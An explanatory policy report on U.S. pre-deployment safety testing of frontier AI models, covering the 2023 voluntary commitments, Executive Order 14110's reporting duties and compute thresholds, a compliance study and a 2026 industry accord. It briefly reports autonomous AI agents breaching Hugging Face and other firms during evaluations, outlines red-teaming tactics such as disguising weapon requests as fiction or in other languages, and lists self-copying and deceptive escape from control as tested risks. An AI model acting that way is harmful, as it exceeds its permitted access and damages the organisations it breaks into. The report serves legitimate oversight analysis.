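# Pre-Deployment Safety Testing of AI Models in the United States and Its Limits

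## What it would take to show an AI model safe before release

Pre-deployment safety testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it to anyone outside the company. These models are large general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions and write software, and developers increasingly sell them as "agents" that operate computers for users. Federal testers focus on whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

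Pre-release testing became national policy in the United States in 2023, when the Biden administration asked the leading developers to test their most capable models before release and to let outsiders test them too. Since then, it has relied mostly on promises and voluntary agreements. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that makes a model's release depend on a federal review, although Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

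### Frontier models, and what counts as release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. That level keeps rising, so any rule needs a way to decide which models count, and drafters have chosen very different measures. In July 2023 the companies limited their promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, the clause excludes a new model that only equals the best one already on the market. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (the 2023 order) used the amount of computation spent on training. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (the 2026 order) uses skill at cyberattack and defense. It defines a "covered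 frontier model" as one that passes a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do.

Some bills in Congress use financial thresholds to decide what they cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A system that nobody has sold yet would seem to fail the revenue condition, so this threshold could hardly trigger a check before release. Another House draft places its duties on the company instead of the model, and defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A model can therefore be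 "frontier" under one of these texts but not another.

"Release" can also mean several things. A developer may give a few customers or researchers access under contract, and can cut them off the same day if something goes wrong. It may sell a public product, either a chat application or an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Anyone can then use the model, but it runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Or the developer may publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. People who download the weights can run the model in private, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026. The U.S. government's testing center assessed the model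 only afterwards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

A model used only inside the company that built it has not been released in any of these senses, but it can still do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the models involved was unreleased. A check required only at release would have come too late for that model.

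### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and safeguard testing

Strictly, "red-teaming" means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or break its rules in order to find flaws, though people often use the word for all testing of AI models. A red-teamer might pose as a chemistry teacher, coax the model over twenty messages toward the recipe for a nerve agent, and record which approach worked. The result is a list of flaws, which may be short because the model is robust or because the team was tired or unimaginative.

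A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. Evaluators might give the model fifty programs with known security holes and count how many holes it finds and how many it exploits within a fixed time. Refusals distort the results because a model that declines to attack a program scores the same as one that does not know how. Developers therefore frequently give government evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

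Safeguard testing measures how well a model's defenses hold in the version the public will get. These defenses include its training to refuse harmful requests, the filters on questions and answers, and the developer's monitoring of accounts. Testers might send several hundred requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, first in plain words and then in disguise (in another language, as a scene in a novel, or in harmless-looking pieces), and count the useful answers. Red-teaming is one way of doing this, which is partly why people confuse the two terms.

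Test results have to be read together, and the same results can support one form of release and count against another. If a capable evaluator, trying hard, finds that a model gives no real help with weapons, weak safeguards matter less. If the model is very good at finding security holes, the case for releasing it rests almost entirely on its safeguards. That case may be sound for a product that runs on the developer's own machines, but it is close to worthless for published weights, because any competent user can remove the safeguards.

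### The demand of 2023

At a meeting with his science advisers on April 4, 2023, President Biden said technology companies had a responsibility to "make sure their products are safe before making them public" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). He cited social media as a warning, saying this powerful technology had reached young people without the right safeguards. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

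A month later he and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Harris used stronger wording afterwards, saying in the White House's *Statement from Vice President Harris After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of their products. She added that every company must comply with existing laws, but none of those laws then required anyone to test a general-purpose AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. She described new regulation as something the administration might advance.

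On July 21 the administration announced voluntary promises from seven companies, those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The first heading in the fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". The promises under that heading were to test, partly through independent experts, and to share information. The longer text of the commitments also begins with a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, then explains that duty as testing the systems, submitting them to outside testing, assessing certain risks and publishing the results.

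Testing a model does not make it safe. A developer could do all the promised testing, find an alarming result, publish it and release the model the next day without breaking the commitments as written. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow.

### Standard, verifier and consequence

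Where the United States does keep unsafe products off the market, its rules have three parts: a standard, a verifier and a consequence. The standard is a stated requirement, precise enough for a product to fail it. The verifier is someone outside the company with enough access and skill to check whether the product meets the standard. The consequence is what the law does when a product fails, such as banning its sale, ordering a recall or fining the company. Without a standard, the verifier can report findings but cannot say whether the product passed. Without a verifier, the company judges its own product, and without a consequence, it can still sell a product that failed.

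Drugs have the strictest arrangement. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To win approval, the company must show, with evidence from controlled trials, that the drug works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's own scientists review the data.

Airlines may carry passengers only in aircraft whose design the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified. The FAA publishes detailed airworthiness standards, including a requirement that an airliner still be able to climb after an engine fails on take-off. The manufacturer demonstrates by analysis and by ground and flight tests that its design complies. The FAA authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf, and this shows how an official verifier can still be not independent enough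 of the company. Congress tightened that arrangement in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed.

Safety rules can be binding without requiring government approval before sale, as they are for cars in the United States. The maker certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests cars already on the market. If a car fails, it faces a recall and its maker may be fined. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, contrasts car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and prescribe national standards, with AI, where companies have largely policed themselves.

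The approach used for cars is probably the most tempting one for AI, since it lets products reach the market quickly. It works for cars because faulty ones can be recalled. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, although that cannot undo a cyberattack that has already happened. Published weights cannot be recalled, so any useful check has to come before release.

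The standard is harder to carry over, because the FDA judges a drug for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has no particular use and its makers keep discovering new ones. The 2023 commitments fairly describe the evaluation of models, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which makes it hard to set a pass mark. Finding a verifier is a more practical difficulty. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to stand in for the government. As for consequences, the 2026 order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

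A promise, order or law about AI testing therefore sets an enforceable standard if it specifies what the model must satisfy, who outside the company can check, and what happens to the company if the model falls short. Very little in American AI policy since 2023 has specified all three.

### The testing center and its three names

The nearest thing to a federal verifier is a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained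 of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Despite this language, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that the body's primary role looked more or less the same.

By October 12, 2026, the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. "The testing center" is the simplest name for it across all three periods. NIST now lists nearly the same six tasks for the center as Lutnick did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". These include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. According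 to ExecutiveGov, the center published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during training and testing, which it developed with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. None of the six tasks gives the center power to demand a model or stop a release.

The latest name change followed Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, in which Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". For now the new term covers the same technologies as the old statutory definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, though Trump asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but a federal document about "SI systems"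 from late 2026 is normally about ordinary commercial AI models. The change did not alter the rules on security, privacy or purchasing, at least under the Marine Corps guidance that The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes.

On the day of that order, Trump and leading technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor their models internally, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". Six weeks later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

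| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make the 2023 commitments at the White House |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 order (14110), with a duty to report test results |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department sets up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST |
| August 2024 | The institute signs its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November 2024 | The American and British institutes publish their first joint pre-deployment test, of an Anthropic model |
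| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| June 3, 2025 | Lutnick announces the testing center's new name, CAISI |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which gives CAISI further evaluation work |
| May 5, 2026 | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the 2026 order (14409), which calls for a voluntary framework for early government access |
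| September 29, 2026 | Trump adopts the term "Super Intelligence" by order (14434); he and company leaders sign the voluntary accord |
| October 2026 | The testing center appears under its third name, CAISSI; Trump's Super Intelligence Force gets 120 days to recommend a federal response |
| November 10, 2026 | Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act, a bill for mandatory review before release |
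| November 13, 2026 | The Pentagon renames its AI office the Super Intelligence Office |

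## What the companies promised, and how far they kept it

Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 commitments. Eight followed the original seven in September 2023, according to the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

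The first seven signers included most of the companies that could then build a frontier model, according to Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The later signers were more varied. They included Salesforce, which sells business software; Palantir, which analyzes data for governments and companies; and Nvidia, which designs the chips on which the others train their models. Elon Musk's xAI never signed.

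All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they should not be used for.
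7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

### The testing promise

Each company promised to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for its major public releases, with help from independent experts. The White House text lists five matters that need significant attention:

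- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use
- whether it helps people find and exploit security holes
- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- harms to society such as discrimination

The list was good for 2023 because it included self-copying and tool use, which were then mostly worries about future models and became pressing once developers started selling agents. But the companies did not say how much testing was enough or what result would count as bad. A company that hired two biologists for an afternoon and one that hired forty for three months could both claim to have drawn on independent experts. The companies also chose the experts themselves and had no duty to show the experts' findings to the government before launch.

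The promise is also less strict about timing than it appears. According to the administration's fact sheets, the companies promised to test models before release. The detailed promise ties testing to "major public releases" but does not require a company to finish it first. The intention is clear enough from the rest of the document, which refers to testing a model's "fitness for deployment", but a company that launched a model halfway through its tests could cite the wording in its defense.

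The companies' promise on reporting is more concrete. They agreed to publish a report for every significant new release within scope, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. They set no deadline for these reports. A company may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself help someone, but the company decides which findings it covers.

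### Which models the promises left out

In July 2023, the promises about particular models, including those on testing and reporting, applied only to models beyond the industry frontier. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed this threshold to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment".

This was a large change for a company behind the leaders. Suppose a company whose best model is weaker than GPT-4 builds a successor that matches GPT-4. The September wording covers the successor, while the July wording excludes it because it does not beat the industry's best, even though it is probably the most dangerous model the company has made. Few of the eight new signers were near the frontier, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The September text does not mention the original seven, and it is unclear whether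 they adopted the new wording.

The September clause also has gaps. A company does not have to test a smaller, cheaper version of its best model, although millions more people may use it, or a specialized model that is excellent at biology but weaker overall. Fist raised the problem of narrow systems in July, and he thought voluntary promises could hardly solve it because far more companies can build such systems. The July text compared a new model with models already released, whereas the word "produced" in the September text also covers models the company has built but not released. On a literal reading, a company with a stronger model in-house could release a weaker one outside the promises, even if the weaker one was better than anything on the market.

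The September text also weakened the testing promise. Companies now had to look at the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition makes sense for an image generator that cannot explain how to grow a virus. For a general-purpose model it is circular, because the company has to judge whether the model is capable enough to need testing before it has tested those capabilities.

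Neither version dealt properly with published weights. The companies promised to guard *unreleased* weights and, according to the accompanying fact sheet, to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and within a day someone had posted a version of one variant online without its safeguards.

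### When the promises end

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause includes no date and does not specify who decides when the condition has been met.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies' 2023 promises survived the revocation of Biden's executive order. But the clause that ends the promises once regulations cover substantially the same issues became harder to apply when states began to legislate. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company could argue that these laws have ended its promises. That argument seems weak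 for promises the state laws do not touch, and the clause does not make clear whether state rules count at all. No one has been given the job of settling these questions, so each company can decide for itself whether its promises still apply.

Critics saw the wider problem within days. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that the White House had given no method for making the companies keep their commitments. Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them. He was thinking mainly of security, where a company can easily meet a commitment on paper with measures that would not stop a competent thief.

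### The compliance study

Without an official check, the best evidence on compliance comes from the study by Wang and colleagues. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the text. For the testing promise, they asked whether the company red-teamed its own models, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the named risks. A company earned a point only if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what it promised.

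They used only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the others by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were so vague that careful readers of the same documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

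The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the other fifteen companies had had more than fifteen months. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better, which seems likely because they are largely about building and releasing large models.

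The companies scored highest on their promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full scores. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still the highest for any promise. Many of these companies were already following an industry standard for labeling content.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used, 17% in the summary or 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir's score. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but the table gives it 100%. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower average, and counting it as 100% produces the higher one.

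Results on testing and reporting matter more for release decisions, and they were poor:

| What the researchers looked for | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by the company's own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the named risks | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Non-public information shared with government | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| A public report of the model's capabilities | 16 |
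| A public report of safety evaluations | 5 |

All sixteen companies told the public what their models could do, which they also do when advertising them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI earned their points for sharing information with the government through their agreements with the federal testing center.

### What the scores can and cannot show

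Scores like these are useful for showing which companies have given the public some reason to believe them. Wang and colleagues also found companies claiming more than their documents supported. Meta, for example, counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, although the promise concerned sharing with other companies and governments. The researchers did not count those releases, but they credited Meta with sharing information with other companies based on other evidence. Salesforce cited a program that pays people for finding security flaws but did not say that the program covered its AI systems, and the researchers gave it no point for the program.

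A low score is weaker evidence, because apart from the promise to publish reports, the companies never undertook to tell the public how they were complying. A company may have tested thoroughly without disclosing it. Companies have the best reason to withhold details about how they protect model weights, since those details could help someone steal them. Some companies may also have had few obligations. Palantir and Salesforce may not have released any model covered by the scope clause during the period, in which case a zero for red-teaming would not mean a broken promise.

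A high score can mislead, because the point for external red-teaming doesn't measure how hard the outside testers tried. The researchers also deliberately gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. Nor do the scores show which steps the commitments caused and which the companies would have taken anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic were red-teaming their models before July 2023, so the White House may have recorded the leading companies' existing practice as much as changed it.

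Most importantly, the study did not score companies on whether a bad test result ever changed a release, because they had made no promise about that.

### Late and missing reports

A study of one flagship model per company will also miss cases where a company published the report for another model late or not at all. Two releases in the spring of 2025 show how much discretion the promises left to the companies.

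Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it its most intelligent model. Paying customers could use it immediately, but Google did not publish the usual model card, a short document describing a model's tests and limits. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a card about three weeks after the launch, and until then the public had only Google's word that the tests had gone well. The 2023 commitments contain no exception for experimental releases, and a model that paying customers can use looks like a public release. But the commitments do not require the report on launch day, so Google could say it kept its promise, but late.

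In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, its name for the same kind of report. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate one. This is a reasonable defense under the scope clause, because OpenAI already offered models that reasoned better. But OpenAI decided for itself that the model was exempt. GPT-4.1 was also particularly good at writing code, and comparing models by overall power can easily miss a gain in one risky skill.

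Neither case shows that a company released a dangerous model. Both companies could give an answer that roughly fitted the wording of their commitments, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether that answer was good enough. The commitments carry no penalty, though a company that breaks a public promise may face a deception claim under consumer law.

### Promises the companies made on their own

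Some companies went further in their own policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause development if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. Critics could object that Anthropic would decide for itself when that condition was met, but the policy did state a consequence for a bad result, which the White House had not obtained.

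In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may just let a less careful rival take the lead. The same reasoning makes any one company's pledge fragile, since it is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind. Because Anthropic could change the policy without anyone's permission, the pledge was of little use to people who had to plan around it.

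The next important pledge concerned verification. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Until then, outside testers typically got a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Embedded evaluators could in principle follow a model through training and watch how staff used it internally. This access matters because the Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation. Their presence would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but the developer would not have to act on one. Their value will depend on how much access they have, who pays them, and whether they can publish their findings. The company could presumably also remove them, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

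### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a new set of joint promises with Trump in the one-page White House accord. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign this time. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) recounts that agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms in the months before the meeting. During those months, the two leading developers were also asking for government guardrails.

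The accord has four layers, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and "alignment" (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not break into technical systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will check them again, and a board committee will receive the reports and must make sure the problems get fixed.

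| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only models more powerful than the industry's best (July text) or the signer's own best (September text) | Models the company trains and deploys, with no threshold of power |
| Stage | Major public releases | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with red-teaming | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
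| Who receives the findings | The public, with exceptions for dangerous details | A committee of the company's board |
| Legal penalty | None | None |
| Link to legislation | Promises end when regulation covers the same issues | Signers accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

The accord is clearly better on scope. A company can no longer avoid its commitments by arguing that a new model is not quite frontier, and monitoring during training covers models that are never released. On paper, that would have included the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. The accord may also apply beyond developers. Crowell & Moring notes that it is written in the name of companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and far more companies deploy such models than train them. Those other companies did not sign the accord and may not follow it.

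The outside check is also an improvement, but a smaller one than the word "auditor" suggests. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If it sets a low bar for biological risk and its monitoring reliably enforces that bar, the auditor can truthfully report that the controls work. A financial auditor, by contrast, applies accounting rules that the client did not write. NDTV Profit observes that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no single method of testing.

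The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might eventually fill the gap. But according to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, and regular meetings among competitors could give them more evidence.

The accord is a step backward in one respect. The 2023 signers had to report publicly on each significant release, and none of the accord's four layers requires this. A study like that of Wang and colleagues would have very little data if companies reported only to their own boards. The 2023 promises have not formally lapsed, so Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, which made them, arguably must still publish these reports. xAI signed only the accord, so neither document requires it to publish them.

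The accord also does not make a release depend on any test result. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company may release the model while it works on them. House Speaker Mike Johnson fairly described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, while Trump compared it to a constitution.

Administration officials followed up by meeting the signers on December 3, 2026, and agreeing on dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. A company may therefore hire its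 auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards the auditor will check, which is a little strange. Still, anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, whereas the 2023 commitments gave outsiders no dates to check.

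## The 2023 executive order: a duty to report test results

The promises of July 2023 left the government dependent on whatever each company chose to share. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some of that sharing compulsory. Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as privacy, hiring and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require the developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and test results. The order did not require them to pass a test or wait for approval before releasing a model.

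### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting security holes, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

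Because an intention to build such a model was enough, the duty could begin before training did. Companies had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

The second item covered the subject on which Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence, and companies could answer it in confidence.

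The order tied the reporting of red-team results to testing guidance that NIST had not yet written. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-copying, and the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, but this interim rule did not require them to do any. Once the guidance existed, companies would have to report how their models performed in tests based on it. This seems to imply that they would run those tests, though the order does not explicitly require it.

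If a developer found that its new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, section 4.2 of the order required it only to report the finding and describe any fixes. Officials could have urged the company not to release the model or looked for another law to use, but the section gave them no power to stop the release. The legal penalty was for failing to report. Under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the duty, a person who willfully withholds required information can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

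### The compute thresholds

Commerce could hardly tell from the definition alone which companies to ask, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that hasn't been built yet. The order therefore set thresholds based on computation, to apply until Commerce replaced them. A general model counted if its training used more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

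A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate the computation before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each parameter.

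A developer that trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If it uses 20 trillion tokens instead, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and it has to report, even though the two models might be almost equally capable.

| Training run | Operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate by Epoch AI) | about 2 × 10^25 | one-fifth |
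| Example with 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | nine-tenths |
| Example with 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | just over |
| Grok-3 (estimate by Epoch AI) | about 4 × 10^26 | four times |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, had to estimate the figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published exact numbers. Both models are far enough from the reporting threshold that moderate errors would not matter. GPT-4, the most capable public model when Biden signed the order, was well below the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Grok-3 was well above it. Musk's xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, but must have planned the model and done much of the training while the order was in force. Section 4.2 therefore applied to a developer that had never signed the voluntary 2023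 commitments.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they built models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs usually achieve less than half the theoretical speed, so about a month is more realistic. The government would thus learn who could train a covered model, even if they had announced no plan to do so.

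Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring U.S. cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The reports would have to identify at least the customer and the training run, but they would not need to include safety test results.

### Why compute is a rough stand-in for danger

Compute has advantages as a threshold. Developers have to budget for it months ahead, outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts small companies, which cannot afford that much compute.

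The threshold's main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula (counting only the parameters in use) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is around a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and a thirtieth of the threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. A fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless someone keeps lowering it.

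The threshold counts only training compute, so it also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which solves harder problems by computing for longer before it replies.

Specialized models were another difficulty, which the lower biological threshold partly addressed. EvolutionaryScale says its protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. The order set no similar threshold for models trained specifically to break into computer networks.

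Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The objection is strong if crossing the threshold triggers expensive restrictions, but weaker for a reporting duty, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, since the government may never learn about it. California and New York nevertheless later used a threshold of 10^26 in their own laws.

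### NIST's guidance and the first survey

The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines to help developers red-team their models. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for judging dangerous abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help provide places to run the tests. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had the same 270 days to plan its own tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

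This division of labor made sense, because without common methods Commerce would have received results it could not compare. One company might report that its model failed a hard biology test and another that its model passed an easy one. The order asked NIST for guidelines and best practices, but not to define which test results should keep a model off the market. NIST's testing center published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024 and was still revising it when the order ended, so the interim wording on red-team results probably applied until then.

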